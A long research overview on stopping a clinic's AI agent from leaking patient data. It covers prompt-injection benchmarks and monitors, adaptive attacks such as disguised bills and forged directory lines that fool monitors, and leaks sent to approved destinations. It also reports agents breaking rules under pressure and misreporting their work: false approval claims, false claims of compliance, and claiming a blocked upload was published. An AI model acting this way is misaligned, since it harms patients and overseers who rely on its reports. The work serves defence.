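Neither system could enforce the clinic's rule as it stands, because patient records usually sit in a database on another machine. Argus starts tracking from files, so a record that arrives over the network wouldn't taint anything. Tether can label a whole database server as sensitive or block connections to it, but it can't distinguish one patient's row from another's. The clinic would still need its rule on `read_record`, and could use one of these systems to control what the agent does with files and commands.

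### What to check before relying on a rule

The clinic can test most of this with a fictional patient who has a distinctive name:

- Open her record, then try to get the name out through every tool, including web searches, calendar invitations and shell commands. The monitor should refuse each attempt.
- Start a new session without clearing the conversation and try again. Then save her details to memory and try the next day.
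- Have one agent read the record and another send the email.
- Ask for her record without permission, then for a patient who doesn't exist, and compare the two answers.
- Using the agent's own account, try to edit the rule, delete the log and choose a new session ID.
- Stop the monitor while a call is waiting. The call should fail. If Argus's monitoring program exits, the processes it has paused stay paused, whereas Tether's researchers counted a timeout as permission.

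## How well do such rules hold up against prompt injection in tests?

The clinic can use a fictional patient to check for leaks it has already thought of, but that won't show how often a determined attacker would get past the monitor or how much ordinary work the monitor would stop. A useful test measures both, because a monitor could stop every attack by refusing every call. Researchers usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of attacks in which the agent does what the attacker wanted, along with utility, which is how much ordinary work the agent still completes.

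Test results also depend on whether the attacker can adapt to the defence. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) describes twelve earlier defences, which mostly filtered planted text or tried to make the model ignore it. For most of them, the reported attack success rate was near zero on a fixed list of attacks. When other researchers designed attacks against each defence, the rate rose above 90% for most of them.

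Attackers also succeed more often when they can make more attempts. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent. Attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. Later Claude models seem to do much better, since all 720 attempts in the July 2026 test failed. But an attacker can keep trying if the clinic's agent searches the web all day.

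### AgentDojo and STAC

Many of these tests use AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated office, banking, travel and team-chat accounts. *AgentDojo* (2024) introduced it with 97 tasks and 629 security test cases, each pairing a user's task with an attacker's goal. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that the attacker's text appears where an agent would naturally find untrusted text, such as in an email or a file. After each run, a program checks whether, for instance, money has moved in the simulated accounts.

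*STAC* (2025) collects 483 attacks in which each tool call looks harmless on its own but the sequence does damage. On average, the agents it tested carried out these attacks 91.2% of the time.

Both benchmarks come with published recordings of runs, so researchers can test a rule without running an agent. But the recordings omit much of what an ordering rule needs, including timestamps, how each call changed the system, and whether the change can be undone. They also contain almost no approvals. In AgentDojo, the user writes one message at the start and none of the 68 tools provides a way to request permission, so nobody can approve anything. STAC's users write more often, but they give permission before the harmful step in only 3 of the 483 chains.

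Kekatos and colleagues searched 1,980 recorded customer-service runs from τ-bench, whose policy requires the agent to get confirmation before changing anything. In 52.5% of the runs, the user gave explicit permission before the change. τ-bench contains no attacks, so these runs can't show whether a rule would catch one.

### Five general rules on recorded runs

Kekatos and colleagues replayed the AgentDojo and STAC recordings through MonPoly, the monitoring program they also used for the consent rule. Their software classified each call by looking for words in the tool's name, so any tool with "delete" in its name counted as destructive. MonPoly then checked five rules, each requiring earlier approval for one kind of action: deleting something, turning off a protection, committing money, sending data outside, or changing a setting or device. All five are precondition rules, and none has the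 form "send nothing after reading a record".

| Recorded runs | Number | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, attack succeeded | 1,931 | 70.1% |
| AgentDojo, harmless | 123 | 29.3% |
| STAC attack chains | 483 | 71.8% |

The AgentDojo runs in the table used GPT-4o without a defence. AgentDojo publishes undefended runs for 22 models, and across these models the rules flagged between 48% and 92% of successful attacks and between 17% and 35% of harmless runs. A formally verified version of MonPoly and an independent program, DejaVu, flagged the same 347 STAC chains, so a bug in MonPoly is unlikely to explain the STAC result.

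The missing approvals explain most of the false alarms. The fourth rule forbids sending anything outside without an earlier approval, so on a recording with no approvals it forbids sending anything outside at all. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a list of risky words would have given the same verdicts. In the banking tasks, where the agent's job is to pay people, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs. In the travel tasks, they flagged 16.5% of successful attacks and 11.1% of harmless runs.

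Classifying tools by name also caused errors. The first version treated any tool name containing "ack", short for "acknowledge", as an approval. It therefore counted `invite_user_to_slack` as an approval and stopped checking for the rest of the run. In one STAC chain, the agent called `confirm_for_deletion` and then `delete`. The rule missed the attack because it accepted the first call as an approval, although a tool's name doesn't prove that a person confirmed anything.

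The clinic's own trace would include answers from `ask_approval`, so its precondition rule could let approved actions through. That should reduce false alarms, but it would also let through any attack that a nurse approved by mistake. We can't estimate the size of either effect from the replay.

Most of the alarms on AgentDojo came early enough to be useful. In 52.4% of successful attacks, a rule fired before the final harmful call, and in another 17.7% it fired on that call. The rest triggered no alarm.

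### Seventy real alarms among three thousand

Suppose the clinic's monitor performed as the five rules did on AgentDojo, and 1% of 10,000 sessions contained a successful attack. The monitor would flag about 70 of the 100 attacks. It would also flag 29.3% of the 9,900 harmless sessions, or about 2,900, so about one alarm in 42 would point to a successful attack.

The firing rate on benign runs is uncertain because it comes from only 123 runs. Its 95% interval is 22.0% to 37.8%, which would mean about 2,200 to 3,700 false alarms. The rate would have to fall to about 0.7% for even half the alarms to be real.

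Kekatos and colleagues conclude that the general rules could flag sessions for people to review but shouldn't block calls. Even for flagging, the rules would do poorly at the clinic, where someone would have to read about 3,000 sessions to find 70 of the 100 attacks.

### A known payee and a forged one

Rules that depended on the data did better. One rule flagged a payment only if the payee hadn't appeared earlier as a sender or recipient in the account data, rather than flagging every payment. A similar rule flagged an email only if its address hadn't appeared in a directory field, such as the participants in a calendar entry.

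| Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Any payment | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Payment to an unknown payee | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| Any external sending or sharing | 42.5% | 15.2% |
| Email to an unknown address | 39.2% | 10.9% |

The GPT-4o recordings include only 25 harmless banking runs and 46 harmless office runs, but the pattern was the same in 700 harmless banking runs from many models. The payee rule removed 75 false alarms from those runs and added none. Still, at a false alarm rate of 24%, the clinic would get almost 2,400 false alarms.

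These rules rely on the trace, and an attacker can write part of it. Kekatos and colleagues added one line to each flagged run that presented the attacker's account or address as an ordinary directory entry. The payee rule then accepted 94.0% of the 403 payments it had flagged, and the email rule accepted 99.0% of the 203 emails. Mentioning the account in an ordinary sentence didn't work, because the software matched only text formatted like a directory field. The attacker had to get past only the monitor, since the model had already proposed the payment.

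The repair that worked was to trust a payee only if the name or account came back in answer to a lookup the agent had made. Trusting only tool results wouldn't solve the problem, because the planted line can look like a tool result. But the planted line didn't answer any lookup, so it no longer fooled the monitor in any run. The repaired rule caught the same number of attacks as the original and raised the same number of false alarms. The two versions gave the same verdicts on recordings without a forged line, so an ordinary test would have missed the weakness.

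A real attack may be harder to exclude. A genuine call to `search_web` can return a planted web page, so the clinic would have to specify which tools and fields it trusts for addresses, such as the contact field in `read_record`. Even that would fail if patients can change their contact details online and an attacker gets into a patient's account, because the address would then come from a real lookup in the real database.

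### What a trace should record

Kekatos and colleagues propose twelve fields for every event in a trace. For an email to Adams, the clinic might fill them in like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| `timestamp` | Monday, 11:00 |
| `actor` | clinic assistant |
| `tool` | `send_email` |
| `action` | send outside |
| `object` | letter about Adams's dose |
| `recipient` | Adams's email address |
| `source` | contact field returned by `read_record` |
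| `approval_id` | number of the nurse's approval |
| `session_id` | number issued by the login server |
| `state_before` | draft |
| `state_after` | sent |
| `trust_domain` | clinic's record system |

With the source and the approval number, a monitor could check that the address came from the right place and that the nurse approved this particular letter. The existing benchmarks don't supply the timestamp, approval, session, state or trust fields.

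Adding the fields to AgentDojo wouldn't be enough, because its user still couldn't approve anything. Kekatos and colleagues suggest combining τ-bench's longer conversations with AgentDojo's labelled attacks. To test the clinic's secrecy rule, such a benchmark would also need harmless tasks in which the agent reads private data and then sends something unrelated.

### From recordings to live agents

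A replay shows whether a rule would have fired, but not what the agent would have done next. After a refusal, a live agent might finish the user's task another way, give up, or try the attack again with a different tool. The ContrAgent result on AgentDojo also came from a replay, while Agent-C's tests on τ-bench used live agents.

CaMeL fixes its program before reading untrusted text. In its original live test in 2025, no attack within its threat model succeeded. According to Narisetty and colleagues, it completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for the undefended agent, and used almost three times as many tokens.

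Two attacks outside the threat model did succeed. In one, the user had asked the agent to make a payment as directed by a document that the attacker controlled. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and AgentDojo's check counted the quotation as a successful attack. Costa and colleagues also set aside two attacks on FIDES, including the hotel case, as outside the scope of its policies. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), Garby and colleagues argue that such cases show a general limit of information-flow defences. A label that marks a document as untrusted can't show whether the user meant the agent to follow it.

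Their reruns of CaMeL also show that its security and utility depend heavily on its policies. With policy checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack, but its utility fell sharply. With them off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against the model MiMo-v2.5. In another task, the user told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. CaMeL wrote a program that could call whichever tool the file named, so fixing the program in advance gave no protection.

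### Attackers that adapt

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that improves its text by testing it on a live, defended agent. It starts with known attacks and ranks them by how often they succeed. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then suggests why attacks failed and writes a new version, which the attacker tries on the agent. After six rounds, the attacker keeps the best new text. It has information about the general kinds of defence but not about which one the agent uses, and its only feedback is whether each attempt worked.

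One attack targeted PIGuard, a filter that deletes sentences it classifies as planted instructions. The original text told the agent to send money before doing anything else, and PIGuard removed most of it. The rewritten text looked like an ordinary bill with a notice that the payee's account had changed. PIGuard removed none of it, and the agent paid the attacker. A similar attack on the clinic would be a specialist's letter giving a new address for test results.

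The table gives results for GPT-4o mini on AgentDojo's banking, travel and team-chat tasks. DataFilter is also a filter. The last three systems restrict what the agent can do. Progent checks calls against rules that a language model writes from the user's request. ROPE refuses a call if a sensitive argument, such as a payee, came from untrusted text instead of from the user.

| Defence | Harmless tasks completed | Fixed attack succeeded | Adaptive attack succeeded |
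|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| PIGuard | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| Progent | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| CaMeL | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ROPE | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |

(The adaptive attack can score lower than the fixed one because Ma and colleagues didn't let the attacker reuse an existing text.)

The filters did much worse once the attacker adapted, but Progent, CaMeL and ROPE did not. Rewording an attack doesn't change where a payee's account number came from. These results are good evidence for restricting actions by the origin of the data, although Ma also led the work on ROPE. All the attacks were attempts to make the agent take an unwanted action, so the results don't show whether labels would stop a leak like the one in the Tuesday-or-Wednesday letters.

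Attacks also succeeded more often when the user left the choice of action to something the agent would read. With PIGuard in place, the adaptive attack succeeded in 54.2% of these cases, compared with 17.3% when the user had specified everything. The difference was much smaller with Progent and ROPE. A nurse who says "do whatever the doctor's note asks" therefore takes more risk than one who says "send Adams his dose", especially if the clinic relies on a filter.

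Across five models, no more than 1.8% of adaptive attacks got past CaMeL. But the models completed only 26% to 53% of harmless tasks with CaMeL, compared with 63% to 90% without a defence. With Claude Haiku 4.5, CaMeL lowered the adaptive attack's success rate from 1.8% to 0.5% and cut utility from 70.2% to 40.4%. Few clinics would accept that loss for such a small improvement, unless a single successful attack would be disastrous or they expected a much stronger attacker.

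*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports different results for CaMeL. On AgentDojo, the most effective type of attack succeeded 0.3% of the time with Qwen 3.8, 28.1% with DeepSeek V4 Flash and 36.1% with GPT-5.6 Luna. The models and attacks differed from those in AutoDojo, and the policies may have too. In another rerun, on the browser benchmark WASP, attacks succeeded more often with FIDES than with no defence. For example, the rate for GPT-5.6 Luna rose from 4.8% to 23.8%. Labels shouldn't make an agent easier to attack, so I would suspect a problem in how that version was set up before blaming the design.

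PACE is a monitor that traces whether untrusted or secret data could have reached a risky call and compares the call's effects with what the user's request authorised. On AgentDojo, the most effective attack succeeded in at most 8.1% of cases with any of the three models, and utility stayed within three percentage points of the undefended agent's.

Li and colleagues also tested each check alone on a smaller set of AgentDojo cases, using Qwen 3.8:

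| Check | Attacks succeeded | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 76.8% |
| Tracing data only | 0.0% | 13.6% |
| Comparing with the request only | 0.0% | 64.6% |

This suggests that the clinic could recover much of its lost work by comparing each email with the nurse's request. She asked the agent to send Adams his dose, so that email can go out even though the dose came from his record. But the comparison depends on her request being clear, and it wouldn't show whether the email contained more than she intended.

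In an adaptive test, attackers succeeded on 21 of 30 targets without a defence and on none with PACE. With so few targets, the true success rate against PACE could still be as high as 11.4%. Each target also required an action outside the user's request, which is what PACE checks for.

Narisetty and colleagues ran a smaller adaptive test of Progent with Qwen2.5-7B, a weak model. Progent reduced the success rate of a standard attack from 25.8% to 4.2%. They then disguised the malicious action as a necessary step that the user had already authorised, hoping that the model writing Progent's rules would permit it. Only 2.6% of those attacks succeeded, but the milder wording may also have made the agent less likely to obey them. Progent cut utility under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%.

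*SafeFlow*, which uses a language model to reconstruct how data moved between agents, was less effective. When attackers hid the data's origin, split the work between agents, or disguised the tool and its target, 20.9% to 24.5% of attacks succeeded.

Better tracking could reduce the loss of useful work. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs influenced a call and drops the labels of the rest. With a Qwen3-8B agent on AgentDojo, it removed half of the unnecessary labels, and an integrity policy still blocked every attack call. However, it missed a real influence in 3.9% of episodes.

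None of these tests includes an attacker who searches for new chains of permitted calls. *STAC* notes that monitors using an agent's history have done well against fixed attacks but haven't been tested against adaptive chains.

### An approved destination

An attacker may be able to steal data by having an agent send it to an approved recipient. In *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, a case study from November 2026, Singh and Srinivasa asked a coding agent to upload a status report to an approved service. The agent also received a planted instruction to send a file of secrets to the same service. The rule checked the destination but not the contents, so it allowed both uploads.

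Singh and Srinivasa combined this rule with a sandbox that had no network access. To let legitimate reports out, a separate program outside the sandbox sent any request that the rule approved. They ran every combination on a local Gemma 4 model and checked which data had arrived and which files had changed, instead of relying on the monitors' logs. The table covers their larger set of tasks:

| Controls | Attack runs that did harm | Harmless runs completed |
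|---|---|---|
| None | 12 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Rules on destinations and protected files | 6 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Sandbox without network access | 0 of 36 | 12 of 24 |
| Both, with approved requests sent from outside | 4 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| The same, plus a search for lines from secret files | 2 of 36 | 24 of 24 |

The sandbox blocked every leak, but it also blocked every legitimate upload. Sending approved requests from outside the sandbox restored the uploads, along with some of the leaks. The search for secret lines caught copied lines. In two runs, however, it missed a secret value because it matched only complete lines and the agent had left out the name that preceded the value in the file. In a separate test, the search also missed an encoded copy of the file.

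One rule in that separate test, much like the clinic's, barred the agent from sending web requests or running shell commands after it had read a listed secret file. None of the six attack runs did harm under this rule. Without controls, all six did, as judged after Singh and Srinivasa decoded what the agent had sent. But under the rule the agent completed only two of six harmless runs, compared with four without controls. The sandbox alone gave the same scores as the rule, because the only harmless task that needed an upload also required the agent to read the secret file first. The test was small and used fixed attacks, but it is direct evidence of the rule's effect on a live agent.

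Singh and Srinivasa then tried approving the content as well as the destination, so the program would send only a fixed public message. It blocked both attack runs, but it also rejected both harmless uploads because the agent had typed a backslash and the letter "n" where the program expected a new line. A second version accepted either form, and it allowed both harmless uploads and blocked both attacks. At the clinic, this could work for standard appointment reminders, but not for referral letters, whose text varies.

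In the live runs, the agent told the user that it had published the report after each of the four refusals by the first version, and it never tried again. A replay could not have revealed this. At the clinic, a nurse could believe that a referral had gone out when the monitor had blocked it. The monitor should therefore tell her directly when it blocks an email, instead of leaving that to the agent.

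## Do models keep the rule when they are only told it?

Suppose the clinic has no monitor and relies on one line in the assistant's instructions: "Send nothing outside after reading a patient's record." A monitor could apply this rule by storing a single bit. The model has to apply the instruction perhaps dozens of calls after receiving it. It also has to detect the trigger, even if the patient data arrives through `list_appointments` instead of `read_record`, and keep track of it while working on other things. If a nurse then asks it to order gloves, it has to refuse this reasonable-looking request because the order would go outside the clinic.

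Researchers have mostly tested these abilities one at a time, using rules about other matters.

### Remembering a prohibition

In spring 2026, Gamage ran 4,416 trials on 12 models for the paper *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*. In each trial, the model helped engineers investigate a fault in a web application. At turn 2, it read a policy file with eight rules. Three required something, such as including the incident number in every response, and five prohibited something, such as using bullet points. At a turn between 5 and 25, the user asked for a long report on the fault, and a program checked the report against all eight rules.

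The table gives the share of reports that followed some of these rules, with 30 trials for each figure:

| Model and rule | Turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 16 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3, include the incident number | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3, no bullet points | 73% | 53% | 33% | 20% |
| Mistral Large 3, no code blocks | 100% | 93% | 77% | 53% |
| Mistral Large 3, never use "however" | 100% | 90% | 97% | 100% |
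| Qwen 3.5, no bullet points | 60% | 37% | 27% | 10% |
| Qwen 3.5, end with a fixed marker | 47% | 23% | 40% | 33% |
| Gemma 4 31B, no bullet points | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Gamage concludes that prohibitions fade while requirements last. Mistral's results on bullet points and the incident number fit that conclusion, but Mistral almost always followed the ban on "however". Qwen often left out the required closing marker. The models may simply have drifted back to strong habits, since they tend to fill technical reports with bullet points and code blocks. Gemma 4 31B used bullet points only twice in 363 trials, including trials with extra tools.

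The amount of text in the context predicted failures better than the number of turns did. When Gamage added descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools, about 10,000 tokens in all, Mistral's compliance with the bullet-point ban at turn 5 fell from 73% to 50%. A clinic that connects its assistant to many tools also adds long descriptions to its context.

All eight rules were about formatting, and none protected a secret or depended on the order of events. Gamage argues that "never use bullet points" has the same structure as a ban on disclosing secrets, but acknowledges that nobody has tested whether models stop following the two rules at the same rate. Developers train models to protect secrets but don't train them to avoid bullet points, so models might follow a secrecy rule for longer. But the clinic's rule also forbids harmless emails, which a model has little reason to treat as dangerous.

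Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, found almost the opposite pattern in single prompts. She gave three models a formatting rule along with extra work, such as a maths problem. Compliance with prohibitions barely fell, but compliance with rules about how to end the response fell by up to 50 percentage points. These figures are rough because she used only six prompts for each type of rule. She suggests that a model can apply "never use a comma" at every word, but has to remember a closing phrase until the end of the response. The clinic's rule is a prohibition that starts partway through the session, so neither study shows how well a model would remember it.

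### Repeating the rule

Gamage recommends restating prohibitions every few turns and says this restores compliance, but reports no experiment testing this. For Mistral, Gamage suggests an interval of at most ten turns, based on when its compliance falls to 50%. A secrecy rule would then fail almost half the time just before each reminder, which a clinic couldn't accept.

Mittal tested a reminder by putting the rule under a heading that marked it as important and adding a sentence at the end of the prompt telling the model to follow it. Compliance was 90% to 100%, compared with 67% to 88% when she used neither. But the prompts with the reminder also left out the writing task that originally came with the rule, so some of the improvement may have come from giving the model less to do.

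### When software summarises the session

A reminder is most obviously useful after the software has replaced the session history with a summary, as many agent systems do when a session approaches the model's length limit. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested this with an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. They asked the agent to suggest emails to delete and added, "don't act until I tell you to". After about 100,000 tokens, a model summarised the session, and the user then sent a message such as "continue", which did not authorise any deletion.

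| Stage | Sessions with an unauthorised deletion |
|---|---|
| Before the summary | 0 of 100 |
| After the summary | 30 of 100 |
| After the summary, with the rule restated | 13 of 100 |

The summary kept the instruction in only 25 of 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the instruction was missing, and in 2 of the 25 where it remained. Restating the rule in the user's next message more than halved the number of sessions with deletions, but the agent still disobeyed in 13.

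Summaries lost constraints in other tasks too. Wang and colleagues inserted 15 different constraints into long chats, tool-using sessions and research sessions, and on average the summaries kept 17% of them. GPT-5.4 mini's summaries kept 98% in the best case and 6.7% in the worst. They also collected 126 constraints that people had written in real software bug reports, and no summarising method kept more than 28.6% of those. Summaries kept more constraints when the history was shorter, when the constraint was stated late in the session, or when it was marked as important.

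To fix this, they had a small model read each of the user's messages, copy any constraints into a separate list, and add that list to every summary. The lists kept 90% to 95% of the constraints, and compliance rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. The questions used to measure compliance had two possible answers, so 54% is close to the 50% expected from guessing.

The clinic's rule is fixed, so its software could copy it into every new context. But the rule applies only after a trigger, so the context must also show that the trigger has occurred. If a summary keeps the rule and Adams's dose but not the fact that the dose came from his record, nothing in the context shows that the rule applies. Wang and colleagues didn't test whether summaries preserve such events. The clinic's software could add "a record has been read" to each summary, but software that tracks this could also block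 the email.

### Refusing a reasonable request

A model can also break a rule that it remembers. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, asked 12 models to recommend a supplier of printer cartridges. The instructions included a regulation on environmental certification, but the certified suppliers cost nearly twice as much as the others. When the regulation was a plain command and the context added no pressure to break it, most of the models always obeyed it. Across framings and pressures, compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5%, depending on the model.

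Requests from managers to save money, appeals from employees with a deadline, and mentions of weak enforcement all led to many violations. Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100% to 34% when the instructions added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400. In 96% of more than 6,000 violations, the rule appeared in the model's reasoning. The clinic should therefore state its rule as a command and leave out the penalty for breaking it.

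Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Unfinished-Bench*, tested agents that use tools, including on rules about sensitive data. They gave 12 open models office tasks that an agent could complete only by breaking a rule, so the right response was to stop and report the problem. Sometimes the user stated the rule in the request, and sometimes it was in an internal document that the agent had to read. In half of these runs, the researchers also told the agent not to stop until it had finished, and sent it back to work up to six times if it did stop. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent broke the rule:

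| Rule and where it was | No pressure to finish | Pressure to finish |
|---|---|---|
| All rules, in the request | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| All rules, in a document | 32.2% | 43.6% |
| Data that must not leave, in the request | 13.7% | 17.9% |
| Data that must not leave, in a document | 42.9% | 46.1% |
| Payments and records that need approval or a check, in the request | 0.9% | 3.3% |
| Payments and records that need approval or a check, in a document | 27.7% | 35.7% |

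Of the rules in the request, agents most often broke those about data. A typical rule protected the records of people who had withdrawn from a study. These rules restricted which data could leave, not what the agent could do after reading it. The payment rules are closer to the clinic's precondition rule, because many required approval before the agent acted.

When agents under pressure to finish broke a rule from a document, the text of the rule had already appeared in a tool result in 98.3% of cases. In one run, Gemma 4 12B's task was to pay out a research grant that had only one of the two required signatures. It stopped twice, but after the second message telling it to continue, it used a payment option meant for a different situation. When the user had stated the same rule in the request, the model did not make the payment, even after all six messages. The clinic should therefore put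 its rule in the assistant's instructions rather than leave it in the staff handbook.

Some agents also misreported what they had done. Muse Glimmer 30B falsely noted on a regulatory return that the finance chief had approved it by email, then submitted it. In 12 of 20 sampled violations, Gemma 4 26B told the user that it had followed the rule. An agent's own account is therefore poor evidence that it kept the clinic's rule.

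### When an attacker makes the request

An attacker can disguise a forbidden action as a routine part of the task. In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) gave agents a secret token and told them to send it only to one trusted server. Each agent then had to summarise a web page containing planted instructions. The agent took one step, either calling a tool or replying to the user. An attack counted as successful if the agent leaked the token after reading that page but not after reading a clean one.

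The first set of attacks used ten familiar methods, such as direct orders and hidden text. The second set mostly disguised the same leak, for example by calling the token a "signature" that the agent had to attach to the summary, or by using a server whose name resembled the trusted one.

| Model | Familiar attacks | Disguised attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.0% | 40.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 10.0% | 62.5% |
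| Qwen 2.5 7B | 10.0% | 62.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.5% | 62.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22.0% | 86.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 26.0% | 27.5% |

The instruction to protect the token had little effect. In a separate run, disguised attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 31.9% of the time with the instruction and 38.1% without it, a smaller difference than Rahman and Kim saw between two runs of the same setup. When they used a broader instruction not to sign, encode, log, append or transmit the token "in any form", none of 120 attacks succeeded. When they kept a list of forbidden actions but dropped "in any form", 48.8% of attacks succeeded.

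For the clinic, "send nothing outside" is safer than "don't email patient records", because the agent doesn't have to decide whether a "signature" counts as a record. But the broad instruction succeeded only against attacks that Rahman and Kim had already written. They also found that the signature attack's success rate ranged from 0% to 100% across five wordings. An attacker who tried three of the five at random would succeed about 96% of the time.

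These models are old. Rahman and Kim found no leaks in 48 attempts against the ChatGPT product, but they couldn't tell whether the model or another part of the product had stopped the attacks. Their rule restricted the destination from the start, so the agents didn't have to detect a trigger or keep track of it over many steps.

### Tests of order

No published experiment seems to have measured how often a model handling sensitive data obeys "send nothing after reading this" when the rule is given only as an instruction. Singh and Srinivasa tested a similar rule live, but they enforced it outside the model.

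There is more evidence on rules that require one step before another. In the tests by Kamath and colleagues, unguarded models broke policies that include such rules in roughly one run in five. In *FIREBENCH*, Zhang, Bei and colleagues (2026) told 11 models to ask a customer for 10 to 15 pieces of information in a fixed order, one question per turn. The best, GPT-4.1, succeeded in 76.3% of trials, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 59.5%. A trial could also fail because the model altered an answer, and the same model played the customer, so not every failure was an ordering error.

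Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) check order more directly in *MANTRA*. They give the agent a plain-English manual and then check its trace, for example for whether it looked for an item in stock before assigning someone to fetch it. The checks also cover missing and forbidden calls, so a task can fail without an order error.

A direct test for the clinic would ask the agent to send the same harmless email twice, once before it opens a record and once after. Without the first request, a model that refused to send anything would get a perfect score. The test would also vary the number of steps between opening the record and the second request, and summarise some of the sessions between those two points.

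### Do newer models make this unnecessary?

The best evidence that models keep a rule they are only told is in *Low Reasoning Effort Is Enough for Routine Office Work by Language-Model Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026). Xu and Wu gave two versions of GPT-5.6 14 office tasks, each with a target that the model couldn't reach within the rules. In one task, the rules required the model to suspend an invoice that had no contract, but a forbidden tool would have processed it anyway. In 840 runs, split between the low and maximum reasoning settings, neither version used the forbidden tool.

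This is a strong result for short tasks with clear rules, and it makes Mistral's failures with bullet points look less relevant. But the model usually had little temptation to break the rule. There were only 30 runs where the model learned that the forbidden tool would count towards its target before it had set the difficult item aside. It obeyed in all 30, but with so few runs the true failure rate could still be almost 10%. A typical run had about 16 tool calls, and no run involved secrets or planted instructions.

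Longer rulebooks remain much harder to follow. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) gave agents office work governed by company handbooks of 20 to 124 pages. The best of 30 model configurations, using Claude Fable 5, met every requirement in 36.2% of trials. Many failures were omissions rather than forbidden actions, and the leaders' scores roughly doubled when the researchers allowed one mistake. But some agents followed an unauthorised request in an email, or carried out a required check and then acted against its result. At the clinic, the second failure would be like asking a nurse for approval, being refused and opening the record anyway.

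Newer models do not always follow rules better. GPT-5.1 with medium reasoning scored 53.5% on the fixed-order questions, well below the older GPT-4.1. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, Muse Glimmer 30B, which Meta released in August 2026, broke document rules in 76.3% of runs under pressure to finish. The similarly sized Qwen 3.8 27B broke them in 6.7%, and GLM 5.3 in 1.0%.

A model that keeps one kind of rule may also fail to keep another. Gemma 4 31B almost never used a forbidden bullet point, but it sent out protected data in 27 of 28 runs when the rule was in a document, even without pressure to finish. The clinic would therefore have to test its own model on its own rule. GPT-5.6's record suggests that a current model might do well, but Xu and Wu's rules banned one tool from the start, whereas the clinic's assistant would have to stop using `send_email` partway through a session.

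## Can models be trained to keep the rule without enforcement?

A model that loses track of an instruction might keep the rule more reliably if it had been rewarded for keeping it during training. The clinic already has most of what such training requires, because a program that checks traces against the secrecy rule can also grade practice runs. Two studies from 2026 used such grades to train small models. OpenAI and Anthropic have also made their largest models much better at ignoring planted instructions.

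### Turning a checker into a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the behaviour in the higher-scoring attempts more likely. A plain pass or fail gives the model little to learn from if almost every early attempt breaks some rule. Elkoussy and Perez therefore give partial credit in AgentLTL, their system from July 2026. Each rule has a weight, and the score is the weighted share of the rules that the trace kept:

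score = 1 − (weight of the broken rules) / (weight of all the rules)

Suppose a nurse asks the clinic's assistant for Adams's dose, and the clinic grades the run on four rules. The assistant must get approval before opening a record (weight 4), open only the record of the patient she named (weight 3), open it only once (weight 3), and send nothing outside afterwards (weight 1). AgentLTL's weights are similar, ranging from 4 for the overall order of calls to 1 for exact arguments. The table gives the scores of three runs with these weights, and again with the weight on sending nothing outside raised to 20.

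| Run | Ban has weight 1 | Ban has weight 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Gets approval, reads the record once, emails it to an attacker | 10/11 = 0.91 | 10/30 = 0.33 |
| Gets approval, reads the record twice, sends nothing | 8/11 = 0.73 | 27/30 = 0.90 |
| Makes no calls at all | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With the small weight, training would favour the leak over the clumsy but harmless run. The larger weight fixes that, but an assistant that does nothing still gets a perfect score, so training also has to reward completing the task.

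In AgentLTL, half the reward is the compliance score, a quarter is for a correct answer, and a quarter is for making calls close to those of a reference run. With this mixture, breaking a rule can increase the total reward. Suppose the nurse wants a referral sent, which the assistant can do only by emailing after it has read the record. Ignoring the reference run, an assistant that sends the email gains 0.25 for finishing the task and loses half of the ban's share of the total weight. If the ban has weight 1 out of 11, the loss is only 0.045, and training would teach the assistant to break the rule. Obeying the ban gives a higher reward only if the ban has more than half of the total weight.

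### Seven models without extra training

Elkoussy and Perez first used the score to measure seven existing models. Each task is a procedure of 2 to 50 tool calls. The tools have names like `tool_a`, and each does simple arithmetic. In one task, the agent calls `tool_a` with 1, then 2, and so on. It adds each even result to a total once and each odd result twice, and stops when the total reaches a target. Software works out the correct sequence of calls in advance and uses it to generate rules about which tools to call, with which arguments, how often and in what order.

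Every model did worst on the checks of the overall order of its calls, passing between 11% and 69% of them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the correct answer in 94.4% of runs but passed only 15.3% of these checks. The check is strict, since one misplaced call in a sequence of fifty fails it. But every model did second worst on the more lenient check, which compares the order of two calls at a time.

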